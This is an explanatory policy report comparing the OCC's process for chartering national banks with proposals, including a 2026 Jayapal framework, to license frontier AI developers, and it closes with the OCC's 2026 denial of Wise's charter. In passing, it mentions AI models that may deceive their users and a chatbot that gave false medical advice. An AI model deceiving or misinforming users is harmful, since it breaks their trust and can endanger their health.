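# National bank chartering as a model for licensing new frontier AI developers

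## What a bank charter is and why it is proposed for AI developers

A bank charter is a government's permission for a bank to exist and do business. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department, grants charters to national banks. Until the OCC grants the charter, a proposed bank's organizers may hire staff, find premises and raise money from investors, but they may not do any banking. Most companies don't need this kind of permission, and their founders can start doing business after filing incorporation papers with a state and paying a fee.

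Federal law currently requires no license to train an AI model, just as it requires none for most businesses. This is true even for frontier AI developers, which train general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. In October 2026, Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office announced a policy framework that would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, modeled partly on national bank charters (*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). The charter would be an entry license, which a company must obtain before it begins a regulated activity. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has granted entry licenses to banks since the Civil War, so its practice is a reasonable place to look for how an AI version might work and where it might not.

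### Entry and supervision

Congress created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in 1863 to charter and oversee national banks. According to its fiscal 2027 budget summary, the OCC supervised 961 national banks and federal savings associations (a related kind of federally chartered lender) at the end of September 2025. Together with 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks, they held about $16.7 trillion in assets. The OCC receives no appropriations from Congress, and about 94 percent of its money comes from assessments on the banks it supervises.

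The OCC approves a new bank in two steps, according to its *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021). The organizers, who are applying to form the bank, first seek preliminary approval. This approval lets them finish organizing the bank knowing that their plan has passed a first review. They then have 12 months to raise the capital and 18 months to open, unless the OCC grants an extension. The bank may do business only after final approval, when the OCC issues the charter. Throughout the process, officials consider factors such as the managers' experience, the capital and the prospects for profit.

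Examiners supervise a bank from the day it opens until it closes. They normally carry out a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, in which they meet the managers and the board and write a report that the directors must review and sign. They do not run the bank, which the OCC says is the bankers' job. They assess whether the managers can identify, measure, monitor and control the bank's risks, and whether the bank could absorb the losses those risks might cause.

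Chartering and supervision rely on different evidence. An official deciding on a charter has a forecast and some résumés, while an examiner two years later has the bank's actual loans, accounts and losses. In fiscal 2025 the OCC spent $1,155 million on supervision and $22.9 million on chartering, a ratio of about fifty to one, and the chartering figure also covers mergers, new branches and other filings by existing banks. The ratio does not prove that entry decisions matter little, since the OCC supervises many banks and considers few new ones in any one year. It does suggest that copying the charter without the examiners would reproduce only a small part of the system.

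Every new charter links entry to supervision by requiring the bank not to depart significantly from the business plan in its application unless the OCC first states in writing that it does not object. A bank approved as a small-business lender, for example, could not switch to financing large commercial real estate projects without that statement. A bank that violates the requirement can face civil money penalties. After three years, the OCC reviews the bank's condition and decides whether to lift the requirement. The OCC imposes it on all new banks because they are especially vulnerable until they reach some stability and profitability, in effect acknowledging the limits of its initial approval. It also warns organizers and investors that its approval does not make a bank free of risk.

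### State or federal charter

A bank's founders can choose between a national charter from the OCC and a state charter. Each state has a banking regulator that charters banks under state law, and this arrangement is called the dual banking system. The choice affects which laws bind the bank, but a state bank with insured deposits still has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

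The reason is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A national bank draws its powers from a federal statute, the National Bank Act, and a state cannot take those powers away. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that barred certain national banks from selling insurance, which Congress had allowed them to do. The Court's test was whether the state law prevents or significantly interferes with the bank's exercise of a federal power, and in 2010 Congress wrote the same test into statute for state consumer finance laws. State law still governs much of what a national bank does, including most of its contracts and property dealings. Preemption is commercially valuable partly because a national bank may charge borrowers across the country the interest rate that its home state permits, whereas a lender without a bank charter generally has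 to obtain licenses and observe rate caps state by state.

Whether an AI developer needs federal permission is a separate question from whether that permission shields it from state law. Congress could answer yes to one and no to the other, and Jayapal's framework would leave state laws in force.

An AI license could also be harsher than a bank charter. Organizers whom the OCC turns away can still apply to a state for a charter. If Congress made a federal license the only way to enter frontier AI development, a refused developer could not apply to a state instead, and a mistaken refusal would do more harm.

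### Licensing a company, a model or a use

A government that wants to license AI has to decide what to license. It can license the company, as it does with a bank. It can license the model (the trained system), much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug before the manufacturer may sell it. Or it can license a use, so that anyone may build the system but a hospital, for example, needs permission before relying on it for diagnoses.

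*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for starting with the company. It covers regulation of every strength, from disclosure duties to the kind of oversight nuclear plants receive, and does not endorse a license. Its reasoning still applies to licensing, because a licensing law also has to define whom or what it covers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against starting with the model because models change quickly. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, with a cost threshold added later. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's computing threshold. Much of the strength of that family of models came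 from new training techniques and from extra computation when answering, neither of which a limit on training computation captures well. If lawmakers instead referred directly to dangerous capabilities, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

Rules on how AI is used apply much more widely than rules on its developers. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill, a business might have had to write an assessment for posting a job advertisement on social media, because the platform's software helps decide who sees it. Users are also badly placed to deal with a flaw that arose in training, such as a tendency to deceive them.

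A company is a steadier target for regulation. As an example, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI with banking, arguing that a lapse in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, while a drug already shipped rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does later.

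That comparison works well for a model that a company runs on its own servers and keeps adjusting, but less well for one that the company has published in full. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and modify once they are on the internet. From then on, the developer's internal controls have little effect, however good they are, and the drug looks like the closer analogy.

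A bank charter licenses a company. The OCC does not approve each loan, but it does approve the bank's business plan, and a new bank must go back to the OCC before it deviates significantly from that plan, such as by starting a new line of business. The charter therefore also limits what the bank can do. An AI charter built the same way might allow a developer to do research but require the regulator's approval before it sold anything to the public.

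Public debate tends not to distinguish between these designs. In Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, praised the October 2026 proposal by saying that the country has long required banks, drug makers and nuclear operators to meet public terms before doing business. All three do have to meet such terms, but a drug maker needs approval for each drug and a nuclear operator needs a license for each site.

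Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, describes a separate license for each stage of AI development. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another before releasing the finished model to customers. He also allows for a single license, closer to a bank charter, that a developer obtains before starting work and keeps by meeting requirements throughout.

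### The proposals of 2023

When the licensing of AI developers came before the Senate in May 2023, witnesses cited models other than banking. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a national or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licenses, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). His precedent was the United Nations' nuclear agency, while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, preferred the FDA as a model, according to TribLive's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023). The law firm Pillsbury listed senators of both parties who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham.

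In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing AI developers in a one-page outline, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies would have had to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, a developer would have needed programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have had to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to keep the industry from capturing it.

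The outline combined all the possible targets of licensing. Companies would hold the licenses, but the rules would apply to them because of either a type of model ("e.g., GPT-4") or a use, such as facial recognition. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted.

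### Why examine a company before it starts

Most businesses answer for harm after they cause it, through lawsuits and fines, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make them careful. This works when money can compensate for the damage and the company can afford to pay. Smith traces the interest in licensing to a worry that some harms from advanced AI would be too severe for that approach. Jayapal's office similarly argues that AI harms can spread faster than enforcement can follow, and that fines neither repair the damage nor reliably deter further harm.

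A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. SB 1047 defined the harms it was meant to prevent as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. A large developer could perhaps pay for damage at the low end of that range, but a new one probably could not. Banking has a similar problem because the federal deposit insurance fund has to cover insured deposits when a bank fails, so the OCC considers whether a proposed bank poses an acceptable risk to the fund.

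The argument for chartering is stronger for AI than for banks in one respect, because some of the harm can't be undone. An insurer can repay a depositor in full, but nobody can recall a model that a foreign government has copied. Smith notes that such a theft could happen during training, before any check at release would apply. This is a good reason to examine a developer's security before it trains a powerful model, but not a reason to think that officials would identify the developers who will cause harm.

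Jayapal's own case for the charter shows the gap. *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) opens with a 19-year-old who died after, in her account, ChatGPT gave him false and dangerous medical information. No payment could undo his death. But OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and released ChatGPT seven years later, so officials examining the founders' plans in 2015 would not have known to ask about a chatbot.

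### What an applicant can show

The main doubt about any entry license is that the applicant has not yet done the thing it wants permission to do, so officials can judge only its plans and the past record of the people and companies behind it. This is tolerable for banks because lending is an old business, and an experienced banker's record is some evidence of how the next bank will do. Even so, the OCC requires only a reasonable chance of success.

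An AI developer's plans are a weaker guide. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's dangerous capabilities are hardest to determine during training, and may sometimes be indeterminate until training ends. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of evaluating models was in its infancy and that even leading developers found new capabilities and safety problems after release. If developers could not predict what their own finished models would do, an official could not predict it from a business plan.

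Plans and records reveal some dangers that lie in the company rather than in any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give examples: a developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret badly, fail to vet its employees, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. An examiner could inspect security and vetting before training began, but only supervision would catch a safeguard that was removed afterwards.

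The doubt also affects applicants unevenly. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, and those companies have been building models for years. They would apply for a license long after entering the field, so officials would have plenty of past conduct to judge. A newcomer would have the least to show and, if the requirements were heavy, the most trouble meeting them. A license meant to control risk could therefore end up protecting existing companies from competition.

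## How the OCC examines an application for a new national bank

At least five people must apply to open a national bank, and they usually become its first directors. They may act for themselves or for a sponsor, an existing company that backs the new bank. The OCC judges their application under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules, Policies, and Procedures for Corporate Activities* (2026). Section 5.20 lists what the agency considers, and section 5.13 covers how it decides. The agency's licensing manual explains how officials apply these rules.

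### Before the application

Organizers can call the licensing staff at an OCC district office, or ask for an exploratory meeting, while they are still working out what kind of bank they want. They then attend a more formal prefiling meeting, which the OCC rarely waives. Before that meeting, they send officials a short description of the bank and its planned activities, a biography of each organizer, the name of the proposed chief executive and the amount of capital they intend to raise. They also summarize any business the bank would do with insiders, such as leasing an office from a director.

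At the meeting, OCC officials go over the agency's policies and raise concerns that could affect the proposal. Staff from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) may attend if the bank will take insured deposits, and Federal Reserve staff may attend if a holding company will own it. Organizers with an unusual idea have the most reason to meet with the OCC early, because the agency expects a filed application to stand on its own and does not see its role as finding alternatives for organizers whose plan falls short.

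### The application and public comment

The organizers file an application form that both the OCC and the FDIC use, along with a business plan. The plan must cover at least three years, or more if the bank will need more time to reach stable profits. Every proposed organizer, director and executive officer files a report on their career and finances, and fingerprints for an FBI criminal check. So does anyone who will hold 10 percent or more of the voting stock. The application must name a chief executive, or the OCC will not accept it.

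The organizers certify that the application contains no material misrepresentations or omissions, and a false statement can lead to criminal penalties. The proposed bank also may not pay anyone a fee that depends on the OCC's decision, and the OCC generally treats such a fee as grounds for denial. A consultant paid only on approval would have a reason to make the plan look better than it is.

Around the date they file, the organizers publish a notice in a newspaper in the community the bank would serve. The public normally has 30 days to comment. Anyone can request a copy of the application, but the organizers can ask the OCC to keep parts of it confidential. Anyone can also request a hearing. The OCC generally grants one only if it finds that written comments would not be enough or that a hearing would otherwise help it decide. Participants may present witnesses and documents at the hearing,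 but the federal rules of evidence do not apply.

### What the organizers have to show

The OCC first considers whether the organizers and any sponsor understand the laws and sound practices that would govern the bank, and it denies applications whose business plans fail to demonstrate this. Officials can generally ask for clarification once or twice without harming the application, but if they have to ask many times, they may decide that the organizers do not know how a bank operates.

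The bank also needs competent managers and directors, with experience relevant to the services it will offer. The OCC judges this mostly from their biographical reports, which officials check independently. It looks for directors who are successful business and community leaders as well as bankers, but if the organizers have little banking experience, the senior executives must make up for it. The OCC can object to a person for one job, such as chief executive, and still accept that person for another, such as head of marketing.

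Directors should buy enough of the bank's stock to show a commitment that is reasonable for their means, though they don't have to be rich. They should not depend on the bank's dividends or fees to pay their own debts. The OCC also reviews insiders' proposed pay and generally objects if they could buy stock at a lower price than other investors. Such a discount could give insiders control of the bank without a proportionate investment and make it harder for other shareholders to remove them if they ran it badly.

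The organizers submit projected balance sheets and income statements to show that the bank can become and remain profitable. Officials check whether the assumptions are reasonable and consistent with the rest of the application. For example, a bank that plans to find its customers online may have underestimated its marketing costs. The plan must also include an alternative strategy, including where the directors would find more capital, in case growth, interest rates or expenses differ greatly from the forecast.

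To judge whether the bank will operate safely and soundly, the OCC has the organizers describe the risks of each product and the policies, staff and control systems that would contain them. If another company will do some of the work, such as running the bank's software, the organizers name that company, supply its financial statements and the contract, and explain how the bank will monitor it. The bank remains responsible for the work, and the OCC can examine the outside company if it sees a need.

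When an established company sponsors the bank, the OCC mainly considers the sponsor's finances, managers and past performance, rather than those of the individual organizers. The sponsor supplies its annual report and up to three years of its filings with financial regulators. It must be able to support the bank's operations and provide or find more capital when needed, and the OCC may require it to commit to that support in writing. A strong sponsor can win approval for a bank in a market where an independent group might fail. A weak one can hurt the application, which the OCC may deny because of trouble at a parent company or one of its other businesses. A holding company that the organizers set up along with the bank does not count as a sponsor, since it has few resources or activities of its own.

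A parent company that sponsors a new bank could use it for its own purposes, so the OCC expects the bank's directors to put the bank's interests before the sponsor's. Federal law also limits a bank's loans to and certain other dealings with its affiliates to 10 percent of the bank's capital for any one affiliate and 20 percent for all affiliates combined.

The bank's name must not mislead people about what it does. The OCC may also consider the risk to the deposit insurance fund and whether the bank's powers fit the purposes of banking law. A bank that will lend to the public and have insured deposits must describe how it will meet the credit needs of its community, including people with low and moderate incomes, as the Community Reinvestment Act requires.

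### Why the OCC judges people and plan together

The OCC evaluates the organizers and their business plan together, and its opinion of one may change its opinion of the other. Because the bank does not yet exist, the plan is some of the best evidence of the ability of the people who wrote it. The plan's soundness also depends on who will carry it out, since a loan program that an experienced team could manage might ruin a bank whose executives had never made that kind of loan.

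Strength in one area can offset weakness in another, but some weaknesses are serious enough to justify a denial by themselves. Weakness in one area can also affect another. Unrealistic earnings forecasts cast doubt on the bank's capital, because larger losses would consume more of it. The OCC demands more of the organizers and the plan where the local economy is weak or competition is intense.

Because the OCC judges everything together, organizers cannot calculate in advance whether they will succeed. The rules contain no scores and few minimum figures other than for capital, and two careful officials could weigh the same application differently.

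### How much capital a new bank needs

The OCC requires a new bank to keep a tier 1 leverage ratio of at least 8 percent for its first three years, or until the OCC expects it to remain profitable. The ratio is the bank's tier 1 capital, mainly its owners' money and retained profits, divided by its total assets. It shows roughly how much the bank's assets could fall in value before that capital ran out. The OCC sets no single dollar minimum for a new bank's capital.

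Suppose a group plans to open a bank with $40 million of capital. It expects to lose $12 million over the first three years because it will be paying for staff and systems before it has many loans. It expects to have $400 million of assets at the end of the third year. The losses would leave $28 million of capital, or 7 percent of assets. To end the third year at 8 percent, the bank would need $32 million left, so it would have to start with $44 million.

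| | Start with $40 million | Start with $44 million |
|---|---|---|
| Losses over three years | $12 million | $12 million |
| Capital at the end | $28 million | $32 million |
| Assets at the end | $400 million | $400 million |
| Leverage ratio at the end | 7% | 8% |

The group could instead keep the $40 million and plan a smaller bank, with $350 million of assets, since the $28 million left after projected losses is 8 percent of that. It would also have to allow for setup costs, because the OCC subtracts any that the bank will bear when it counts capital. If those costs came to $2 million on top of the projected losses, the group would need to raise $46 million to reach $400 million of assets.

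Even $44 million leaves no room for error, because the bank's ratio would fall back to 7 percent if it lost $16 million instead of $12 million. The projected losses come from the organizers' forecast, so officials have to believe the forecast before they can accept the amount of capital as sufficient. The OCC can also require more than 8 percent, and generally wants more capital from a bank with an unproven strategy, a narrow or unusual set of products, or strong competitors. Capital lets the OCC approve a plan without being certain that it will work, because the owners lose money before depositors or the insurance fund do.

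### The investigation

The OCC aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application. During that time it checks the background of each insider and normally sends examiners on a field investigation. They interview the organizers, executives and main shareholders to assess whether these people could carry out the plan and whether the projections are realistic for the market. They may also meet community groups, local officials and competing banks. At the end, the examiners discuss their findings with the organizers in general terms.

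The OCC conducts a field investigation for every bank proposed by an independent group and for most of those sponsored by a bank holding company. It gives the results a lot of weight, but they do not determine its decision on their own.

Some established banking companies can avoid the full review. If a holding company's largest bank meets the OCC's standards, the company's application for another full-service bank receives preliminary approval automatically unless the OCC intervenes. Approval comes 45 days after the OCC receives the filing or 15 days after the comment period closes, whichever is later. Current rules extend this treatment to holding companies whose largest bank has less than $30 billion in assets, is well capitalized, and is not under certain enforcement orders. The OCC can remove an application from the fast track if it raises a significant concern or if the new bank's services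 would differ materially from those of the existing bank.

### The four outcomes

The OCC can approve an application, approve it with conditions, deny it or return it without a decision. It attaches standard conditions to every new charter, so in practice every approval of a new bank is conditional.

The OCC may add conditions to suit the particular bank. For example, it might require more capital or a written promise of support from the parent company. It can also make the bank agree in advance to steps it will take if it misses its projections, such as raising more capital or finding a buyer. That agreement can include a plan to sell, merge or close the bank at no cost to the FDIC.

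The rules allow the OCC to deny an application if it has a significant supervisory or compliance concern about the applicant, if approval would be inconsistent with law or OCC policy, or if the applicant fails to provide information that the OCC needs and has requested. The OCC's *Filing Decision Process* (2026), a bulletin issued in June, says that the agency "plans to" deny applications on these grounds, whereas the regulation says that it "may" do so.

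The OCC must explain a denial to the applicant in writing. Under the bulletin, it also plans to publish every denial so that others can see how it applied its criteria. In 2026 it published its denials of Wise, a money-transfer company, and bunq, a Dutch online bank. A rejected applicant can submit a new application or appeal to the agency's head of licensing or its ombudsman. If the head of licensing took part in the original decision, the OCC may send the appeal elsewhere.

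The OCC returns an application, without deciding whether the bank deserves a charter, when it lacks the information needed to judge it. It can do this before officials have begun any meaningful review, for example if a biographical report is missing, or later, if the organizers respond inadequately to a request for more information.

The OCC says it may return an application if the organizers have not defined all products and services "with particularity," including how they would put them into operation. The organizers must also fully define the governance, risk management and compliance systems for those products. The bulletin gives no examples, but a plan to offer "payment services to businesses" would probably be too vague. Officials would need to know what kinds of payments the bank would handle, for which customers and through which systems, and who would check them for fraud and money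 laundering.

The OCC describes the bulletin as a reminder of existing practice. Its 2021 manual already told organizers to file a complete application and expect to give only general clarification afterwards. But the manual also said the OCC would tell them about significant deficiencies before acting, and organizers who relied on that could now have an application returned before a meaningful review begins. Skadden's *Bank Charter Update* (2026) therefore advises applicants to prepare a complete package, recruit strong managers early and talk to the regulators before filing.

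The OCC can either return or deny an application when the applicant fails to answer a request for information. It plans to publish all denials but has made no similar commitment for returned applications, so the public may learn less about why those failed. A licensing agency that wanted its refusals to guide later applicants would have to decide whether to explain returns too.

### From preliminary approval to opening

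The OCC can change, suspend or withdraw preliminary approval, which is not a contract, if an important fact changes before the bank opens. The 12 months for raising capital and the 18 months for opening both begin at preliminary approval, so a group that took the full 12 months to raise its capital would have six months left to open.

The OCC seldom extends either deadline, and usually only for delays outside the organizers' control, such as bad weather or a late building permit. If the approval expires, the organizers must return the money they collected from investors. The OCC generally takes a failure to raise the capital within a year as a sign that the market does not support the bank, so investors have an informal veto over a plan that officials liked.

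Organizers may start selling stock before preliminary approval, once the OCC has accepted their application as complete and they have met the securities rules. An application is complete when it contains the required information, and officials may not yet have considered the plan's merits. The money from stock sales goes into escrow at another bank, and selling all the stock early does not entitle the organizers to approval.

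During the organization phase, the group hires the rest of the managers and staff, prepares the premises, writes policies, tests its computer systems and buys insurance against employee dishonesty. It also meets any special requirements in the approval letter. It must tell the OCC promptly about significant changes, including a new chief executive, a new product or a different way of raising capital. The OCC then decides whether to let the work continue, add conditions or revoke the approval. If the proposed bank has changed enough, the OCC may treat the original application as abandoned and ask for a new one.

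The preopening examination is the last major check. The organizers request it at least 60 days before they hope to open, and examiners visit at least 14 days before that date. The OCC can use the examination to review the bank's final plans for managing risk. Unlike the officials who read the application, the examiners can look at actual systems, policies and staff, although the bank still has no customers. The OCC may shorten or skip the examination for a sponsor it already knows well.

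If the examiners find a problem, such as a computer system that is not ready, the OCC can delay the opening until the directors fix it. If the organizers have not met its requirements, the OCC can also refuse final approval, without which the bank cannot get a charter.

### What binds the bank after it opens

The OCC watches a new bank more closely than an established one. For the first three years, the bank must normally have an outside auditor examine its accounts every year and keep its leverage ratio at 8 percent or more. The OCC can also block the appointment of any new director or senior executive. The regulation gives it this power for at least two years, and the standard conditions for new banks extend it until the three-year review. Without this power, a bank could win approval with experienced managers and replace them soon after opening.

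The bank must also seek approval before deviating significantly from its business plan, which similarly constrains its activities. A significant deviation is a material change to the plan or the bank's operations, or a new product, service, activity or market not in the plan. Examples could include lending to riskier borrowers, replacing local deposits with money raised through brokers, or starting to rely heavily on the parent company for funding.

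Missing a financial target is not in itself a significant deviation, but the reason for missing it might be. Suppose the bank in the capital example opened with $44 million and had $500 million of assets at the end of the third year instead of the planned $400 million. If the extra growth came from launching a credit card that was not in its plan, the bank should have asked the OCC first. If it came from making more of the small-business loans the bank had planned, it could still be a significant deviation, depending on the kind of growth. In either case, with losses still at $12 million, the bank's leverage ratio would be 6.4 percent, which would break its capital condition.

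When a bank proposes a significant deviation, examiners assess how much risk it would add and whether the bank could manage that risk and absorb the losses. The OCC then sends a letter stating that it objects, does not object, or does not object if the bank meets certain conditions. It must publish letters that contain enforceable conditions. The OCC accepts that a bank may need to change course when its market changes.

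The OCC can nullify its approval, even after the bank has opened, if it discovers a material misrepresentation or omission in the application, such as a founder hiding a past fraud. It can also do so if it approved the bank by mistake or contrary to law.

### The FDIC and the Federal Reserve

Most organizers need more than the OCC's approval. A national bank that will offer insured deposits needs the FDIC to agree to insure them, and the company that will own the bank usually needs approval from the Federal Reserve. Either agency can stop the bank from opening as planned, even if the OCC approves it.

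The FDIC decides on deposit insurance separately from the OCC because its own insurance fund is at stake. The agencies encourage organizers to file with both at the same time, and they may share interviews and background checks. The OCC gave preliminary approval to Erebor Bank, a new bank for technology companies and other customers, on October 15, 2025, and the FDIC (2025) approved its deposit insurance on December 16.

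In August 2026 the FDIC adopted a two-phase process for applications received after August 15, described in its *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026). American Banker's *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants* (2026) pointed out that the process resembles the OCC's two steps. An applicant that meets the requirements receives a contingent authorization within 120 days of applying. The FDIC gives its approval within the next 12 months, once it has received more information and the organizers have finished the main work of setting up the bank.

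According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the FDIC acknowledges the application within three business days. Within 30 days it reviews the business plan, projections and ownership, asks for anything missing and begins background checks. Its staff interview the organizers within 90 days, and by day 120 it sends a letter listing what the bank must do before final approval.

In the second phase, the FDIC reviews the contracts, policies, internal controls and remaining appointments that the organizers could not have completed earlier. It asks the organizers to agree in writing to the conditions it will impose. After final approval, examiners from the FDIC and the chartering agency inspect the bank about 30 days before its planned opening. The bank must open within 18 months of the contingent authorization.

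The FDIC's deadlines may not match the OCC's, because each agency counts from its own decision. If the FDIC gave its contingent authorization two months after the OCC's preliminary approval, its 18-month period would end two months after the OCC's. The organizers would still have to meet the earlier deadline or persuade the OCC to extend it.

An application that the FDIC considers inadequate could cause a longer delay. The OCC says it will return or deny such applications, but Davis Polk noted that the FDIC has not explained what it will do with an applicant that has not met its standard after 120 days. If the FDIC left the application pending, the time the OCC allows could run out while the organizers waited. Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, nevertheless welcomed the new process as consistent with his agency's efforts to encourage new banks (OCC, 2026).

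Unlike the OCC, the FDIC reviews draft applications before organizers formally apply. It expects to give its overall comments within 60 days, though a complicated proposal may take longer. Organizers who start early enough can also use those comments to improve their OCC application.

A company that will control a new national bank must get the Federal Reserve's approval to acquire it before the OCC will grant final approval. The company generally becomes a bank holding company, which brings Federal Reserve supervision and limits on its other businesses. These limits can matter more to a large commercial company than the charter itself, because they might prevent it from continuing in its main business.

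Some banks need neither of these further approvals. National trust banks, whose permitted activities the OCC clarified in *National Bank Chartering* (2026), generally take no deposits and need no deposit insurance. A company whose only bank is a national trust bank typically does not become a bank holding company. The OCC may then be the only one of the three agencies that must approve the new bank, so no other agency would check the application for mistakes the OCC missed.

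## Two refusals in 2026: Wise and bunq

The OCC refused a charter to Wise, a British money-transfer company, on July 21, 2026, and to bunq, a Dutch online bank, on August 4. It published its reasons for both decisions. In *How Wise's OCC rejection creates demand for bank AML experts*, Pizzolato (2026) described the Wise decision as the agency's first public denial of a financial technology company's application, after more than two dozen charter approvals that year.

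Federal bank regulators almost always tell a weak applicant privately that it is likely to fail, so it can withdraw without harming its reputation, according to experts cited by Seay (2026) of S&P Global. The public learns little from a withdrawal about what the regulators thought was wrong. The two denial letters are therefore unusually good evidence of how the OCC applies its criteria to an application it finds inadequate.

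### The bank Wise proposed

Wise moves money between countries by keeping accounts in many of them. Wise's *Application to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) gives the example of an American customer who pays dollars into Wise's account at a U.S. bank, and Wise then pays the recipient in euros from its account in Europe. The service is faster and cheaper where Wise can connect directly to the central bank's payment system. After it gained direct access in Britain in 2018, Wise cut its fees there by 20 percent and its settlement time from 15 minutes to 20 seconds or less. In the United States it had no direct connection and relied on other banks.

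Wise planned to change this by setting up a bank, Wise National Trust in Austin, Texas, and obtaining a master account for it at the Federal Reserve, which would let the bank make payments directly. It would have been a national trust bank without insured deposits. Wise planned to move American customers' accounts, which hold several currencies and come with a debit card, to the bank. The bank would also have processed payments for Wise's other companies and for outside financial institutions.

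Wise National Trust would also have acted as a fiduciary, legally bound to manage money in its customers' interests. It planned to invest their balances through a trust or place them at insured banks on their behalf. Wise's existing American company, Wise US, had no experience with this work.

The new bank would have been small. Wise planned to give it $35 million of capital and about 25 employees of its own in the first year. Wise US already had more than 750 employees. Other companies in the group would have supplied much of the bank's technology, customer service and compliance work.

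That included work against money laundering. A bank's anti-money-laundering program is its system for verifying customers' identities, monitoring their transactions for signs of crime and reporting suspicious ones to the government. Wise National Trust planned to "adopt and enhance" the program of Wise US. Wise presented this as a strength in the application because the group had more than 1,000 operational compliance staff. The new bank's anti-money-laundering officer would report to its chief compliance officer, whom Wise had not yet hired.

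### The consent order of July 2025

Wise applied on June 16, 2025. On July 9, Wise US settled with the regulators of California, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Nebraska, New York and Texas, which had licensed it to transmit money. The states can enforce the terms, which are set out in the State Money Transmission Regulators' public *Consent Order*.

The order followed an examination by nine states in early 2024, covering July 2022 to September 2023. The examiners found that Wise US had reported some suspicious activity late, had problems with the data it used to monitor transactions, and had not arranged independent reviews of its program often enough. It also had not promptly corrected some deficiencies found in earlier examinations and audits. The states issued their examination report in August 2024, so Wise had known of these findings for about ten months when it applied to the OCC.

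Wise US agreed to pay a $4.2 million penalty, about 1.6 percent of the $269 million in revenue that Wise attributed to the United States in its 2024 financial year. The changes it had to make were more burdensome. Wise US had to improve its monitoring within 90 days, hire an independent firm to test the program, and review accounts it had closed over a two-year period to see whether it should have reported any. It also had to send the states quarterly progress reports for two years, and only half that period had passed when the OCC refused the charter.

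Wise US did not admit wrongdoing and said it had already made significant fixes. A spokesperson told American Banker (*Wise fined $4.2 million for multistate compliance lapses*) that the company had cooperated fully and was investing heavily in compliance. California issued a separate order on its state-specific requirements.

### Why the OCC refused Wise

In *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026), the OCC first found that the application did not show that the new bank would comply with the law. Because the bank would depend on the rest of the group for its anti-money-laundering work, the OCC expected Wise or Wise US to have a program suited to the whole group's volume and risk. It could not count on the new bank having an effective program until Wise had fixed the existing deficiencies and built a stronger program across the group. It also found that the organizers had not adequately addressed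 key deficiencies in their proposed program.

The OCC added that a bank has more anti-money-laundering duties than a money transmitter. It acknowledged that many applicants face the same increase, but Wise US had a record of failing to meet its existing requirements, and the application did not persuade the OCC that the new bank could meet additional ones.

The OCC's other findings were that the organizers were not familiar enough with national banking law and were "part of long-standing AML/CFT deficiencies at Wise US." (AML/CFT stands for anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism.) The letter names no individuals in these findings. According to the application, one of the five organizers was the president of Wise US and another was its chief financial officer, who took that post only in 2024, after the period the states examined.

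The OCC also found that the proposed managers and directors lacked sufficient competence in anti-money-laundering and fiduciary work. Several had worked at large banks, including the proposed chief executive, who had led digital products at Goldman Sachs, and a director who had held senior posts at KeyBank and Bank of America. But the organizers' biographies in the application mention no experience of running a trust department or an anti-money-laundering program. The OCC evidently wanted experience in the particular work the bank would do, not just in banking generally.

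The proposed chief executive appears to have left Wise in December 2025, according to Banking Dive, which cited his LinkedIn page. The OCC did not mention this in its letter.

It also made no finding against the bank's capital or its prospects for profit. Wise had reported a pre-tax profit of about $608 million for its 2024 financial year and could have put more money into the bank, but that did not make up for the group's compliance record.

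The Independent Community Bankers of America had also argued that the OCC should refuse Wise because cross-border payments were too far removed from the fiduciary work for which trust charters exist (ICBA, *OCC Denial of Wise's Application Highlights Deficiencies*, 2026). The OCC did not adopt that argument. It objected to Wise's lack of fiduciary experience, which a later application could remedy with different managers.

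### How much the consent order counted

The OCC wrote that enforcement actions such as the consent order "are important to, but do not ultimately control," its decisions on charters. An order against a sponsor therefore does not automatically bar a new bank. The OCC assesses for itself the problems behind the order and whether they would affect the bank.

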